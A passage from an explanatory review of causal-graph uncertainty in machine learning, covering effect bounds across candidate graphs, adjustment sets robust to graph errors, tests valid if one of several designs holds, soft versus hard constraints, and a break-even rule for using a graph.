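3. It changes the numbers in the direction that makes the estimate smaller, with a penalty for graphs that contain loops, and repeats the process until the estimate stops falling.
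4. A second search looks for the largest estimate in the same way.

A variant first draws an order for the variables and allows arrows only from earlier to later ones, which rules out loops. It cannot easily force an arrow to be present, so it treats even arrows that are certain as uncertain, which can widen the bounds.

In simulations with linear data, the first version's bounds contained the true effect in 97% of cases and the variant's in 100%. With non-linear data, the first version's bounds contained it in 99% of cases. The bounds covered 93% to 99% of the exact range found by trying every graph, and on average they were 2.2 to 2.5 times as wide as that range. Part of the extra width was added deliberately to allow for sampling error.

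Padh and colleagues also used data on 747 low-birth-weight children to estimate how much home visits by specialists raised later test scores. The outcomes were simulated, so the true effect was known to be 4.7 points. They ran the PC algorithm with the variables in different orders and treated an arrow's presence or absence as certain if it was the same in every run. The resulting bounds, 2.4 to 7.2, contained the true effect, but each end had a standard deviation of about 2 across resamples of the data.

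The guarantee depends on the list of certain arrows being correct. An algorithm can make the same mistake in every run, which excludes the true graph from those considered. The method also assumes no hidden common causes, and the search may miss the most extreme graph.

### The price of a cautious graph

Including more arrows in the graph is safer, but it can make the answer useless. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* demonstrates this by adding false arrows from two valid instruments to the outcome, in a setting where the treatment and outcome share a hidden cause. The last column shows the part of the range that more data of the same kind would probably not remove.

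| Graph | Range for the effect | Part that more data would not remove |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.01 to 0.41 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| One false arrow | −0.23 to 0.59 | −0.16 to 0.52 |
| Two false arrows | −0.35 to 0.67 | −0.32 to 0.64 |

Both wrong graphs had extra arrows and, as expected, gave ranges that contained the correct range. But with the correct graph, a developer could conclude that the treatment increases the outcome. A single unnecessary arrow made that conclusion impossible, and a larger sample would not have restored it. The experiment did not test graphs with missing arrows, which could have given a narrow range that excluded the truth.

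### Adjustment sets that survive errors

A developer who needs a single estimate can still choose an adjustment set that is valid in many graphs. In the earlier two-covariate example from *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets*, adjusting for both covariates is valid in every graph where adjusting for only one is valid. It can remain valid when the true graph is five steps from the assumed one, where each step adds an arrow or a hidden common cause. The analysis assumes that both covariates precede the treatment, so it does not cover reversed arrows that would turn one of them into a mediator.

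Hu and van der Pas address the risk that some arrows in the graph are reversed. They assume that the developer knows which variables are linked and that the treatment precedes the outcome, but not which way the other arrows point. Their method samples many graphs, favouring those that fit the data well, and chooses the adjustment sets that are valid in the most sampled graphs. They tested it on random graphs of 6 to 20 variables with 100 data points each.

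| How adjustment sets were chosen | Share valid in the true graph |
|---|---|
| From many graphs, with the true links known | 66–81% |
| From many graphs, with the links estimated | 60–72% |
| From one estimated graph, with the true links known | 41–52% |

Using many graphs also reduced the average squared error of the estimated effect by about a third to a half when the true links were known. Still, at least a fifth of the chosen adjustment sets were usually invalid. Unlimited data would not always help. In one of their examples, three graphs fit equally well. Adjusting for nothing is valid in two of them, but the third, which is the true graph, requires adjusting for a variable. Choosing the set that is valid in the most graphs therefore gives the wrong answer. The same happened with recourse advice that worked under most graphs but failed under the true one.

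### Relying on one of several designs

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether an effect exists. Yang and colleagues developed a test for this that is valid if at least one of several designs is right, even if nobody knows which. It estimates the effect with each design and multiplies the estimates. If the true effect is zero and one design is right, that design's estimate will approach zero as the sample grows, and so will the product. A product that is clearly different from zero is therefore evidence of an effect.

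As an example, the paper tests whether smoking changes blood glucose, using data on 3,477 people. Back-door adjustment could fail because health-conscious people smoke less and eat better. Front-door adjustment through high blood pressure could fail because smoking also reduces appetite. Earlier high blood pressure, used as an instrument, could fail because diet affects both blood pressure and glucose. The test requires only one of the three designs to be right, even if the same hidden variable invalidates the other two.

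This protection makes an effect harder to detect. Suppose two independent designs give estimates of 0.30 and 0.10, each with a standard error of 0.05. Their product is 0.03, with a standard error of about 0.016, so the result falls just short of significance, although the first estimate alone is six standard errors from zero. If a wrong design gives zero when the effect is real, the test will rarely detect the effect, no matter how large the sample is.

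The same reasoning gives a partial answer in the surveillance example. All three estimates are negative and far from zero, so surveillance reduced individual protest if any one of the three sets of assumptions holds, but the size of the reduction remains open.

### A hard constraint or a weighted penalty

A developer can also hedge by building the graph in less strictly. A hard constraint fixes the influence of a supposedly spurious feature at zero. A penalty only makes that influence costly. In a linear model with one feature of variance 1, adding λ × weight² to the average squared error reduces the feature's weight from w to

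w / (1 + λ)

With λ = 0 the graph has no influence, and a very large λ amounts to a hard constraint.

A simple model shows why a value in between can be best. Suppose the graph is right with probability p, in which case the feature will be useless when the system is in use. Otherwise it will remain as useful as it was in training. If the developer keeps a share k of the weight, the expected squared error from this choice is

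w² × [p × k² + (1 − p) × (1 − k)²]

The expected error is smallest when k = 1 − p, or λ = p / (1 − p). With p = 0.7 and w = 1, it is 0.30 with a hard constraint, 0.70 without the graph and 0.21 with the best penalty. In hindsight, one of the other two options would always have been better than the penalty, but the penalty avoids the largest error.

The developer should choose λ using validation data in which a spurious feature's link to the label differs from that in the training data, like the resampled sets that Landeiro and Culotta used for their scaling constant. Choosing λ by fit to ordinary validation data would favour a weak penalty even if the graph is right, because the spurious feature predicts the label there too.

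Few studies directly compare hard and soft versions of the same graph. The closest evidence is in *UNMASK*, which compares several ways to reduce a classifier's reliance on the patterns it found. One method erases the directions in the model's internal representation that correspond to the patterns. On sentence pairs, this lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Softer methods combine the classifier with a simple model that uses only the patterns, so the classifier benefits less from learning them. These methods kept accuracy within 1.2 points of the original, and the best of them gained 12.6 points on a test designed to expose such shortcuts.

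On toxic comments, however, erasing and the basic softer method did about equally well on the worst group, at 65.4% and 66.0%. The methods also differ in more than strictness, so the results do not show that penalties are generally better.

Soft methods can still remove too much. On toxic comments, the researchers compared the softer method using *UNMASK*'s patterns, most of which named social groups, with the same method using a list of insults. With *UNMASK*'s patterns, for each of eight groups, the classifier wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments that mentioned the group but missed more toxic comments about it.

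### A break-even rule

Suppose that building in a right graph improves a system by G, while building in a wrong one makes it worse by L, both compared with the same system without a graph. If the graph is right with probability p, building it in helps on average when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means

p > L / (G + L)

The following numbers are illustrations, not estimates from experiments:

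| Gain if the graph is right | Loss if it is wrong | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.8 |

With the first pair of numbers, a developer should use the graph even if it is probably wrong. This might be the case when the graph is used to adjust for a variable that clearly precedes the treatment. The second pair requires more confidence than "probably right", as might be the case when the graph is used to justify removing a feature that could be a real sign of harm.

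The expected gain depends on how likely a distribution shift is, because even a correct graph can lower accuracy when nothing changes. In the Twitter experiment, adjustment gained about 20 points under a large shift and lost 2 points without one. If such a shift has a 30% chance, the expected gain is 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 2 = 4.6 points. If a wrong graph would lose 3 points, the graph would need at least a 39% chance of being right for adjustment to break even.

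The rule treats a graph as either right or wrong, but almost every graph contains some error, and some errors matter much more than others. Deleting one arrow hardly mattered on average in the audit of image classifiers, while reversing one arrow in the two-forum example changed the effect from 0 to 0.36. L is therefore an average over many possible errors, and a few severe ones may account for most of it. A developer who must avoid severe failures needs to examine the severe errors separately. People trying to evade a safety classifier may also search for errors in its graph, which would make the loss larger in use than in tests.

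The data also cannot supply p when the competing graphs fit equally well, so the developer has to judge it. A rough judgement may be enough. For example, if the developer knows only that p is between 0.3 and 0.6, the decision is still clear in both rows of the table.

The rule also leaves out the option of running an experiment first. With p = 0.5 and the numbers in the first row, building in the graph immediately gains 3 points on average. A conclusive experiment beforehand would raise this to 4, because the developer would then build in the graph only if it was right. In the second row, the developer would gain nothing without the experiment and 1 point on average with it. The experiment adds 1 point in both cases, so it is worth running if that gain justifies the expense.

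G and L usually measure accuracy, which leaves out other harms. A wrong graph can lead a system to give people false reasons for its decisions even when the decisions are no worse.
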